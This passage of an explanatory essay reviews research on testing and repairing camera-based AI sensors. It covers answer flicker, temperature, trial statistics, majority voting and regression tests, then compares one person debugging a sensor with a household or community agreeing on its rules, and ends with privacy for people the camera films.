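Liu and colleagues propose changing the tool so that users have to state their own preferences. It could ask yes/no questions, such as whether they usually keep a lot of things on their desk, or offer personas. An "organized chaos" persona accepts a full desk if everything is neatly arranged, while a "minimalist" wants very few objects. The user's choice would determine the first set of criteria.

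They have not tested either idea in Gensors. Personas might even make the problem worse, because a user who picks "minimalist" accepts a whole set of criteria at once. The questions seem more promising, since the user decides on one preference at a time. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) provides some related support. It describes generative active task elicitation, in which a model asks the user open-ended questions, or generates edge cases and has the user give the right answer. The researchers conclude that this kind of interaction can overcome many of the difficulties people have in specifying what they want through prompts or examples alone.

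A sensor tool could combine the two by asking the user for the right answer before each suggested test. *fAIlureNotes* (Moore, Liao and Subramonyam, 2023) describes a tool with a similar step for designers who work with vision models. The designer records what the model should do with an image, runs the model, and compares its output with what they recorded. This takes little extra effort and stops the model's answer from influencing the user's idea of what is correct. The woman with the cluttered desk, for instance, would have decided how to count her pile of notebooks before she saw the sensor's answer.

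## How can a user tell a real failure from chance, and check that a fix lasts?

A user who decides on the right answer before a test can still draw the wrong conclusion from it, because the sensor may answer differently on the next run. In Liu and colleagues' study of Gensors, some sensors alternated between "cluttered" and "uncluttered" while the desk stayed the same. This happened with both the plain prompt and Gensors, and the explanations changed too.

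One participant's prompt counted "lots of papers" as clutter, and her sensor's explanation switched back and forth between too many papers and just a few. She suspected that this clause caused the switching. She and two others took flickering as a sign that the sensor's output was uncertain and their instructions needed refining. One of the three kept a tally, such as "cluttered" in three of the last five runs, to see which answer the sensor gave more often.

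A tally is more informative than the latest answer, but five runs are very few. A sensor that reports clutter in 30% of runs will report it in at least three of five runs about 16% of the time.

### Why the answer changes

A multimodal model writes its answer in small pieces. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next piece and picks one. The temperature, *T*, adjusts these probabilities before the pick:

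adjusted probability ∝ (original probability)^(1/*T*)

Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 60% and "no" 40%. At a temperature of 1, it answers "no" in 40% of runs, and at 0.8 it does so in 38%. At 0, it always picks the more probable answer, "yes".

A temperature of 0 removes the randomness from choosing an answer, but the probabilities can still change from frame to frame. If "yes" has a probability of 51% on one frame and 49% on the next, the answer flips. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) turned off random sampling and shifted pictures sideways by up to 16 pixels. At least one shift changed the answer for 17% of pictures with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 19% with GPT-4o. Counting was among the least stable skills they tested, so a criterion like "Object Count" may be especially prone to these flips. Some answers changed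 even when the probabilities weren't close to 50%. In one example, a two-pixel shift changed an open model's answer about whether a picture showed two butterflies, and the probability swung widely.

Answers can also change when the input is identical. A company's servers process requests in batches, whose size depends on how busy the servers are. Different batch sizes can change the order of the calculations and therefore the rounding. Willison (2025) quotes research from Thinking Machines Lab that identifies this varying load as the main cause. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) reports results that fit this explanation. Over 31 evaluations of the same 625 images at temperature 0, GPT-4o's accuracy varied slightly, while three open models gave the same results every time.

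The variation can be much larger with video. Li, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video*, had Gemini 3.1 Pro screen 43 home videos of preschool children for signs of autism. In each of the eight versions of their system they tried at temperature 0, between 16% and 37% of the videos changed label across repeated runs. Those runs used different random seeds, but accuracy also varied by 7 percentage points across five identical requests to the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are hard judgements, so a sensor that checks whether a door is open probably changes its answer less often.

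Gensors checks criteria at temperature 0 and has a model form the verdict at 0.8. If the criterion labels on screen stay the same while the verdict flickers, the verdict step is the likely cause. The user can replace that step with the AND or OR rule or, if the chosen model allows it, lower its temperature in the settings. According to *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for language models, some reasoning models do not accept a temperature of 0.

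A fixed scoring rule can't stop a model's observations from varying between runs. Li and colleagues' full system has a model list what it observes in the video, then adds up fixed weights for those observations to reach a verdict. It labelled 74.4% of the videos correctly in all three runs, compared with 60.5% for a single prompt, though the system also included other improvements. Eight videos still changed label between runs because the observations varied.

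The three participants were right to treat flickering as a warning. In one of Rosenfeld and colleagues' tests, an open model answered 79% of all questions correctly, and 91% of those where no change to the picture, rewording or translation altered its answer. The other 9% of those unchanged answers were wrong, so a sensor that never flickers may still be wrong.

### How many trials are enough

If a sensor errs on a scene with probability *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance of no error in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A sensor that errs 20% of the time therefore has a 51% chance of passing three trials in a row (0.8³ = 0.512).

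| Error rate on the scene | Chance that three trials show no error | Trials needed for a 95% chance of seeing an error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 5 |
| 20% | 51% | 14 |
| 10% | 73% | 29 |
| 5% | 86% | 59 |

Gensors runs every three seconds and would complete fourteen trials in about 40 seconds, but trials on consecutive frames aren't independent, because the result of one helps predict the next. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) points out that adjacent video frames are often highly similar. If glare hides a coin in one frame, it probably hides it in the next.

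A formula from survey statistics shows how much this matters. If every pair of runs has correlation *ρ*, then *n* runs are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones for estimating the error rate. With a correlation of 0.5, 14 runs are worth about two.

Running the sensor several times without moving the coin shows how much the model's answer varies on that scene. To find out whether the sensor can detect partly covered coins in general, the user has to move the coin, preferably at another time of day or with the lamp on. Few people will do that 14 times for every criterion, so it makes sense to save the effort for criteria where a missed event would be dangerous, and to accept three or four trials for a criterion such as a messy desk.

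### When a vote helps

Liu and colleagues suggest running the same prompt several times with different settings and taking a majority vote, once model calls become cheap and fast enough. This works well against random errors. If each run independently errs 20% of the time, a vote of three is wrong about 10% of the time and a vote of five about 6%. But voting doesn't help with a scene on which the model errs more than half the time. At a 60% error rate, a vote of three is wrong 65% of the time.

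Saluru (2026), in *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering*, tested voting with Gemini 3.1 Pro on 172 questions about short clips. The answers had to be inferred from clues such as the direction of someone's gaze. Three runs at temperature 0 disagreed on 18% of the questions. A majority vote scored 77.4%, compared with 78.5% for a single call. Voting clearly didn't help much, though a gap of only two questions doesn't show that it is harmful. Saluru found that the same misreadings, such as counting one person twice across two shots, tended to recur in two or more runs. Li and colleagues' single prompt also repeated its errors. It flagged nine of the 31 typically developing children in all three runs, so a vote would have flagged them too.

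When the three runs disagreed on a question, Saluru sent it to a different company's model, Claude Opus 4.8. On a larger set of 1,001 questions, this raised accuracy from 67.0% for the best single run to 68.4%. The gain is small and comes from one benchmark. The method also can't correct a wrong answer that all three runs agree on, because that question never reaches the second model.

For a camera, a vote over successive runs also delays the alarm. A sensor that runs every three seconds and needs three positive answers out of five may take nine seconds to report an event, even if every answer is right. That delay is acceptable when the sensor is checking for a messy desk, but not when it is checking for a toddler climbing towards a knife. It would also be better to display the tally along with the winning answer, because otherwise the user no longer sees the flickering that prompted three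 participants to improve their instructions.

### Checking a repair

The man whose sensor treated a stack of dissimilar books as tidy got the right answer after he reworded one criterion and added a picture. How much that proves depends on how often the old wording failed. If the old wording misjudged the stack in 80% of independent trials, it would produce three correct answers in a row less than 1% of the time, so three correct answers after the edit would almost certainly mean that the edit helped. If it misjudged the stack in only 20% of trials, it would produce three correct answers in a row about half the time. It therefore helps to count failures before changing anything. Even then, small differences are weak evidence. If a sensor fails in five of ten trials before an edit and two of ten afterwards, scattering those seven failures at random over the 20 trials would put two or fewer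 in the second ten about 17% of the time.

After repeating the original case, the man could rebuild the stack in a different order, move it to the edge of the desk, and use other books. Using other books would check whether the model responds only to stacks that look like the one in the added picture. If he considers a stack of equal-sized books tidy, he should test that too, because the new wording might make the model flag every stack.

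He should then run a regression test, re-running earlier cases to check that the change hasn't broken anything. For example, a bare desk should still pass and an obviously chaotic one should still fail. Because Gensors checks each criterion separately, he needs to repeat only the cases for the criterion he changed, plus a few for the verdict. With a single long prompt, any edit could affect any answer, so he would have to repeat every case. With either tool, he would also have to repeat every case when the company replaces the model.

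Rebuilding old scenes by hand is tedious. Gensors already stores past frames and answers, so it could run a reworded criterion on saved frames and list the answers that changed. Liu and colleagues don't describe such a feature, though Botender, a tool that online communities use to design a chatbot, includes saved cases. Saved frames would also let the user repeat exactly the same scene, but they become less useful once someone moves the camera.

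Flickering also complicates regression tests. If the sensor errs 5% of the time on each of ten saved cases, there is a 40% chance that at least one will fail even if the edit broke nothing. The user should rerun a failed case several times before undoing the edit.

### Instructions that fit only one scene

A machine learning model overfits when it matches its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. A prompt can overfit in a similar way when its writer keeps adjusting it to the scene in front of the camera.

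The participant whose sensor flickered over papers had this trouble with her plain prompt. After it flagged a single container, she added "One glass is not a problem." This covered the glass on her desk but didn't specify whether one mug is acceptable, or a glass next to an empty can, and it might even lead a model to ignore glasses altogether. Rewording another part of the prompt didn't help either, and she said of her efforts, "it's making it worse not better."

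A general rule, such as "Two or more empty food or drink containers are clutter," would have been easier to test. She could have written it with the glass in mind and then tried it on scenes she hadn't used to write it, such as one mug, two glasses, or a can and a plate.

A system can look better on the cases its makers used to adjust it. Li and colleagues first tested their system on the same 43 videos they had used to set the cut-offs for its score, and it detected 63.9% of the autistic children. When they checked each video with cut-offs chosen from the other 42, the detection rate fell to between 58% and 61%. The drop is modest, perhaps because they adjusted only a couple of numbers. Someone who adds a clause to the prompt after every wrong answer makes many more adjustments, and so has more ways to fit the prompt to one desk.

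A repair can also depend on its exact wording. When Rosenfeld and colleagues reworded questions without changing their meaning, about a third of an open model's answers changed at least once. A user can check for this by rewording the new clause and testing the sensor again. If the sensor fails again, the repair depended on the phrasing and may not work after small changes in the scene either.

### From a description to a retrained model

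Older image classifiers have no prompt to reword, so repairing them usually means further training, as it did in AdaVision. *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches* (Murty, Manning and colleagues, 2022) instead lets developers correct text models with written rules, such as "if a review gives 2 stars, the sentiment is negative". *Clarify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2024) similarly turns a person's description of an image classifier's error into a correction.

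Clarify shows the user images from one category, with the correctly classified ones on the left and the misclassified ones on the right. The user completes the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ____ in it." If a model recognises blue squares but not red ones, the user might write "red". CLIP, which compares images with text, then separates the images that match this description from those that don't. Clarify shows a score for how well this separates the errors from the correct answers, and the user can revise the description.

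Once the user is satisfied, Clarify divides the training images for that category in the same way and retrains the last layer of the classifier. The training minimises

max(average loss on matching images, average loss on other images).

The classifier can't make up for failing on red squares by doing even better on blue ones, because only the larger of the two averages counts.

Lee and colleagues recruited 26 non-experts, who spent an average of 2.7 minutes on each of two sets of images. One set, Waterbirds, shows land birds and water birds against backgrounds of land or water, and classifiers tend to rely on the background. Using the participants' descriptions raised accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background from 63.4% with ordinary training to an average of 69.8%. In the other set, which shows faces with different hair colours, accuracy on the worst group rose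 from 31.1% to 83.7%, although balancing the categories during training was enough to raise it to 65.8%.

These averages use each participant's most effective description, which the researchers identified from results on the hidden groups. A user without those results might choose a worse one. The Waterbirds repair also lowered accuracy over all the birds from 96.0% to 84.1%. A regression test on ordinary pictures would have caught this drop, but a test of only the worst group would have shown just an improvement.

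The researchers also used Clarify themselves on ImageNet and found 31 groups of images that a classifier often got wrong, including sliding doors on cars. Retraining raised average accuracy on these groups from 21.1% to 28.7% and lowered overall accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. This fix was much cleaner, but the classifier still misclassified more than 70% of the images in those groups.

With a multimodal model, a user can add the description to a criterion without retraining. Clarify's immediate score would still be useful in a tool like Gensors. A user who had marked 20 saved frames as right or wrong could type a new clause and see how many errors it corrected and how many correct answers it made wrong.

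## How does debugging by one person differ from reflection by a group?

A user who marks saved frames as right or wrong usually judges them alone. This works for a sensor that watches the user's own desk. When several people live with a sensor, they may mark the same frame differently, and the tool then has no agreed answer to compare with the model's.

Kuo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Botender*, present a tool that generates scenarios for online communities to discuss while they design a chatbot. They call these scenarios case-based provocations, and they distinguish them from the edge cases in Gensors, which help one user debug a sensor. The two activities differ in five main ways:

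| | One person debugging | A group reflecting |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides what counts as a failure | The sensor's owner | The members, by discussion or vote |
| What makes a case useful | The model may get it wrong | The members may judge it differently, or dislike what their own rule implies |
| What disagreement means | The model or the wording is at fault | The members may want different things |
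| What follows a bad result | A new wording, camera position or model | A discussion, then a new rule or a change of mind |
| When testing ends | When the owner trusts the sensor enough | When enough members accept its behaviour |

### A coat and a pram

In an invented example, five flatmates share a hallway camera whose sensor reports anything out of place. One evening it reports a person by the door, but the frame shows a long coat on a hook. All five mark the report as wrong. Four of those votes add nothing, because any one flatmate could have dealt with this detection error alone by turning on the lamp or moving the coat and repeating the test.

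The next day, the sensor reports a pram by the stairs. Two flatmates have a baby, and they mark the report as wrong because the pram always stands there. A third agrees. The other two mark it as right because they have to squeeze past the pram with their shopping.

All five flatmates see a pram in the frame, and the model detected it too. A more accurate model still could not satisfy all of them, because "out of place" is not defined precisely enough. A single owner could fix this by adding a clause, but the flatmates first have to agree on which clause to add.

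The pram is the more useful case for the group, although the model handled it correctly. An automated search like SABRE or REVELIO would probably discard the pram, because such a search looks for wrong answers, not for cases where people disagree about which answer is right.

Voting also serves a different purpose among flatmates. It made sense for Zensors' crowd workers to vote on the number of glasses on a bar, because a worker who disagreed with the others had probably miscounted. The flatmates who object to the pram haven't miscounted anything, so outvoting them settles what the sensor will do without correcting an error.

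An owner might stop testing after fourteen correct answers in a row. More trials would show the flatmates how reliably the model detects prams, but not whether it should report them. They stop testing when enough of them accept the sensor's behaviour, and they have to decide how many is enough. Botender requires three votes in favour of a change by default, though a community can adjust the number. Under that default, three of the five flatmates could exempt the pram over the objections of the other two.

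### What a majority counter hides

In Botender, members can save cases and mark each one good or bad. The tool then shows how many cases a majority has marked good, how many bad, and how many are tied. A counter like this would record the coat and the pram as two bad reports, although the vote was 5–0 on the coat and 3–2 on the pram. A flatmate who glanced at it would conclude that the sensor had made two mistakes and might look for a better model.

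The result for the coat is firmer than the result for the pram, because three flatmates would have to change sides to reverse it, rather than one.

When online communities tried Botender, members could still notice split votes on individual cases. One participant described spotting a case without full consensus, which started a small discussion. A household tool could make these splits easier to spot by showing the vote count, such as "3–2", next to each result and listing the closest votes first.

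### Adjusting the rule and the judgments

Kuo and colleagues connect this use of cases to reflective equilibrium, a method proposed by the political philosopher John Rawls. People compare their general principles with their judgments about particular cases. When a principle and a judgment conflict, they can revise either one, and they continue until their principles and judgments agree.

The flatmates might start with the rule "Report anything on the floor." It covers the pram, but also the doormat and the shoe rack, which all five want to keep. They replace it with "Report anything that blocks the way to the door." The parents accept this, then realise that the open pram blocks the way for someone carrying shopping. They keep the rule and change their judgment, and everyone agrees that the sensor should report the pram when it is open but not when it is folded against the wall. Later, a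 parcel blocks the door for five minutes and nobody wants an alert, so they limit the rule to things that stay for half an hour.

Each change came from a case that conflicted with the rule or divided the group, and Kuo and colleagues point out that such cases are often the most useful. A coat on its hook would not be reported under either "Report anything on the floor" or "Report anything that blocks the way to the door", so it would not have helped the flatmates choose between them.

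The agreed rule still needs ordinary debugging. It may be hard to judge from a picture whether something blocks the way, so the flatmates could put tape on the floor and have the sensor report anything that crosses it. One of them can then test alone whether the model detects a black umbrella lying across the tape at dusk.

One person can also use reflective equilibrium. The woman with the cluttered desk did a little of this when deciding whether a neat pile of notebooks counted as one object. A group may never agree, for example if the parents have nowhere else to put the pram. Agreement also doesn't make a rule fair. If all five flatmates dislike bicycles, their rule and judgments can match perfectly and still be unreasonable towards a friend who cycles over.

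### When people write the cases themselves

Some of the same researchers had earlier built a tool to help a group write its own rules, described in *PolicyCraft* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2024). People write most of the cases. A user who sees a flaw in a rule adds a case, then answers separately whether the current rule would allow it and whether it should be allowed. Other members vote on the second question and can see each other's votes only after casting their own.

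If the majority vote conflicts with the rule, a yellow message suggests editing the rule. If the rule is ambiguous but most people agree about the case, the message suggests clarifying the rule. If most people are unsure, no message appears, because the case needs more discussion first. Anyone who edits a rule must also check how the new version treats the cases attached to it, which amounts to a manual regression test.

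Asking two questions separates disputes about wording from disputes about what people want. The flatmates might disagree about whether "out of place" covers a pram or whether they want alerts about prams. Rewording the rule settles only the first disagreement. However, the yellow message has the same weakness as the majority counter, because 3–2 and 5–0 votes both trigger it.

Kuo and colleagues tested PolicyCraft in two university classes, where students wrote rules for using generative AI in their coursework. In each class, they randomly assigned students either to PolicyCraft or to a version with rules and discussions but no special features for cases. Over three days, 32 students used PolicyCraft and 36 used the simpler version. At the end, each group voted on its own rules:

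| | Class 1, without cases | Class 1, PolicyCraft | Class 2, without cases | Class 2, PolicyCraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules written | 31 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Rules with majority support | 7 (23%) | 14 (74%) | 7 (37%) | 8 (73%) |
| Average entropy of the votes | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.27 |

"Majority support" required upvotes to exceed downvotes by more than half the number of participants. Among five flatmates, a 4–1 vote would meet this standard, but a 3–2 majority would not.

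Entropy measures how evenly a vote splits. If *p* is the share of upvotes and *q* the share of downvotes,

entropy = −(*p* log₂ *p* + *q* log₂ *q*).

A unanimous vote has an entropy of 0 and an even split has an entropy of 1. The flatmates' vote on the coat would score 0 and their vote on the pram 0.97. A rule that everyone rejects also scores 0, so low entropy does not necessarily mean support.

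Students who used PolicyCraft found it significantly easier to understand why people agreed or disagreed. They also built on each other's cases more often. In 32% of their edits and new rules, they responded to a specific case someone else had shared, compared with 19% in the other groups.

The results are encouraging, but they come from only four groups, and students within a group influenced one another. Both teachers co-wrote the paper. In the second class, PolicyCraft's percentage was higher mostly because students wrote fewer unpopular rules; the number of well-supported rules was almost the same. Students from outside the classes did not rate PolicyCraft's rules significantly better, and some found them too detailed to keep track of. The tool seems to have helped students agree, but the study doesn't show that it helped them write better rules.

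PolicyCraft could also use a language model to suggest cases and rules, but the 32 students used this feature only 26 times. Some preferred to discuss cases from their own lives because they found the generated ones too similar and less reliable. Botender's users, by contrast, took nearly all of their saved cases from its generator. Botender, the newer tool, may generate better cases, or people may find it harder to think of odd conversations with a bot than of awkward situations in their own coursework.

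### An unclear picture or a real dispute

Flatmates may split 3–2 because they want different things, or because the hallway is so dark that nobody can tell a pram from a shopping trolley and they are guessing. *Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) separates ambiguity, which is the uncertainty each person feels about a case, from disagreement, which is a difference between people, who may all feel certain.

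To measure both, Chen and Zhang ask each person for a range of acceptable ratings instead of a single number. With two people and a scale from 0 to 1, the measures are:

ambiguity = average width of the two ranges

disagreement = overlap expected by chance − actual overlap

The overlap is the share of one person's range that the other person's range covers. The overlap expected by chance would equal the width of the other person's range.

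Suppose a parent rates how out of place the pram is at 0 to 0.2, and a flatmate who has to squeeze past rates it at 0.8 to 1. Ambiguity is only 0.2, because both are fairly sure. Disagreement is ambiguity minus overlap, and their ranges don't overlap, so it is 0.2 − 0 = 0.2. If both rate an object in a dark frame at 0.1 to 0.9, ambiguity is 0.8 and overlap is 1. Disagreement is then 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, meaning they agree more than chance would predict. The flatmates should discuss the pram, but they only need better lighting to judge the object in the dark frame.

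Chen and Zhang tested this approach with online workers, who rated the similarity of 50 word pairs and the toxicity of 50 comments from Wikipedia discussions. For the most ambiguous tenth of the items, they added context, such as the comment that someone was replying to. Ambiguity fell by 21.4% for the word pairs and 25.7% for the comments. Other workers discussed their differing ratings and wrote guidelines for future raters. With these guidelines, disagreement on the most disputed tenth fell by 22.2% for the word pairs and 11.2% for the comments.

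Each tenth contained only five items, and unusually high scores tend to fall when researchers measure them again. However, context did not significantly reduce disagreement on the most disputed items, and guidelines did not significantly reduce ambiguity on the most ambiguous ones. This is some evidence that matching the remedy to the cause mattered.

Applying one remedy to every item worked less well. When Chen and Zhang added context to all of them, average disagreement rose by 2.06% for word pairs and 3.54% for comments, though neither increase was significant by their standard. An increase would make sense because people who can see what an object is may find they disagree about it. When the researchers simulated choosing a remedy for each of the most uncertain items, average ambiguity and disagreement both fell slightly, but again not significantly.

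The discussions were also expensive. Forty workers each earned $20 for about an hour of discussion, and they produced 11 guidelines after the researchers removed duplicates, so each guideline cost over $70. Some were narrow, such as the rule that comments about policies rather than people are not toxic. Similarly, five flatmates could easily spend an evening discussing the pram and end up with a rule that covers only prams.

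### Many people report, but a developer decides

A group can also find failures without jointly deciding what counts as a failure. *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (Cabrera, Druck and colleagues, 2021) describes Deblinder, a tool that helps developers find patterns in short written reports from many users. In the paper's opening scenario, a system at passport control detects whether travellers are wearing glasses. Travellers can write a sentence when the system is wrong, and after a month the developer has thousands of reports.

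Deblinder groups similar reports on a map so the developer can look for a common cause. The developer then tests the suspected cause by finding similar pictures or altering an existing one. Cabrera and colleagues tried collecting short tags too, but found that people needed whole sentences to describe actions and complex details.

The researchers trained a glasses detector that was over 99% accurate and had crowd workers describe its mistakes. Ten AI practitioners tried the tool and found consistent failures and evidence for them. Retraining the model with more data on those failures improved its performance.

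This arrangement suits a glasses detector because travellers know whether they are wearing glasses, and a developer can check the photograph. It would also work for the coat in the hallway. With the pram, it could mislead the developer, because people tend to report failures and stay silent when they are satisfied. The developer would receive three complaints about false alarms and might exempt the pram, then receive two complaints about missing alerts the following week.

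In more recent studies, groups have examined text-to-image systems. In *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 45 people looked for harmful or biased output from the image generator Stable Diffusion over three weeks. They compared pictures from different prompts and could discuss and verify each other's findings. Ten people who develop generative AI products then reviewed the tool and some of the reports and found the results insightful.

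Other tools help people notice more in generated images. *MIRAGE* (2025) shows the output of several image generators side by side, which may help users spot details they would miss in one model's images. *Vipera* (2025) suggests criteria for examining generated images, somewhat like Gensors suggests criteria for a room.

No study appears to have tried collective edge cases on a camera sensor. The evidence for group use comes from studies of chatbots, course rules, written ratings and image generators. A camera makes group use harder in practice because someone has to stage each scene in the real hallway or share saved frames with everyone who votes.

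### Speed, knowledge and power

One person can test a sensor and reword it within minutes, and often knows things about the home that outsiders don't. Liu and colleagues point out that a toddler "getting into mischief" could mean unrolling the toilet paper in one household and drawing on a sibling's face in another. A parent can add the right clause immediately. Waiting for a group vote would needlessly delay an obvious fix, such as making a sensor detect an uncovered power outlet.

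One person's knowledge of the home includes their assumptions about everyone else in it. If one of the parents had set up the hallway sensor alone, they would have treated the pram as part of the normal scene, and no test would have revealed the problem of squeezing past it. A group can discover such problems before the sensor is in daily use. The flatmates could save time by marking the frames separately, leaving the errors everyone agreed on to one person, and meeting only about the frames they disagreed on.

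A vote doesn't remove differences in power. If one flatmate owns the flat, the others may hesitate to vote against the owner's wishes. PolicyCraft hides earlier votes, which might reduce this pressure a little, but it can't do much if everyone sees the result afterwards. Kuo and colleagues acknowledge in both papers that their tools alone can't overcome existing power relations.

In the PolicyCraft study, the teachers made the best-supported rules official, so they kept the final say. The students still raised issues that a teacher might not have. For example, one of their rules prohibited teachers from using AI to grade work or write feedback.

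An administrator of one online community that tried Botender wanted to remove tasks from its bot without waiting for anyone's vote. Kuo and colleagues note that a community could allow this by requiring only one vote and letting only one administrator edit. The tool would still generate scenarios that expose disagreements, but one person would decide what to do about them.

### People who are filmed but have no vote

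Everyone who walks through the hallway may appear in the frames, but only the five flatmates vote. If all five agree that the sensor should report anyone who stands in the hallway for more than two minutes, their cleaner would set it off every week. Neither a majority counter nor a measure of disagreement would reveal a problem, because the flatmates voted unanimously.

Kuo and colleagues base PolicyCraft partly on a principle from Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources: people affected by rules should be able to take part in changing them. Such participation is difficult to achieve even within one community. In the largest community that tried Botender, six people designed a bot for a server with 429 members.

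The people a camera affects often don't belong to the group. Kristi Buckley's camera generated alerts about her neighbour's house and car, and the student in Baltimore County had no say in what the school's gun detector treated as suspicious. Group testing can increase the intrusion, because to vote on a disputed frame, the group has to keep and share a picture of whoever was passing.

A tool could generate cases about visitors, such as a cleaner waiting for a lift home or a friend who needs the handrail. These cases might prompt the flatmates to reconsider their rule, but they can't replace the views of real visitors. In an early study for WeAudit, Deng and colleagues observed that people often found problems when they drew on their own experience. One participant had more to say about pictures of places where they had lived.

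The flatmates would probably learn more by asking the cleaner. She might suggest a longer time limit, or she might object to the camera itself, which the flatmates wouldn't find out by voting on the accuracy of its reports.
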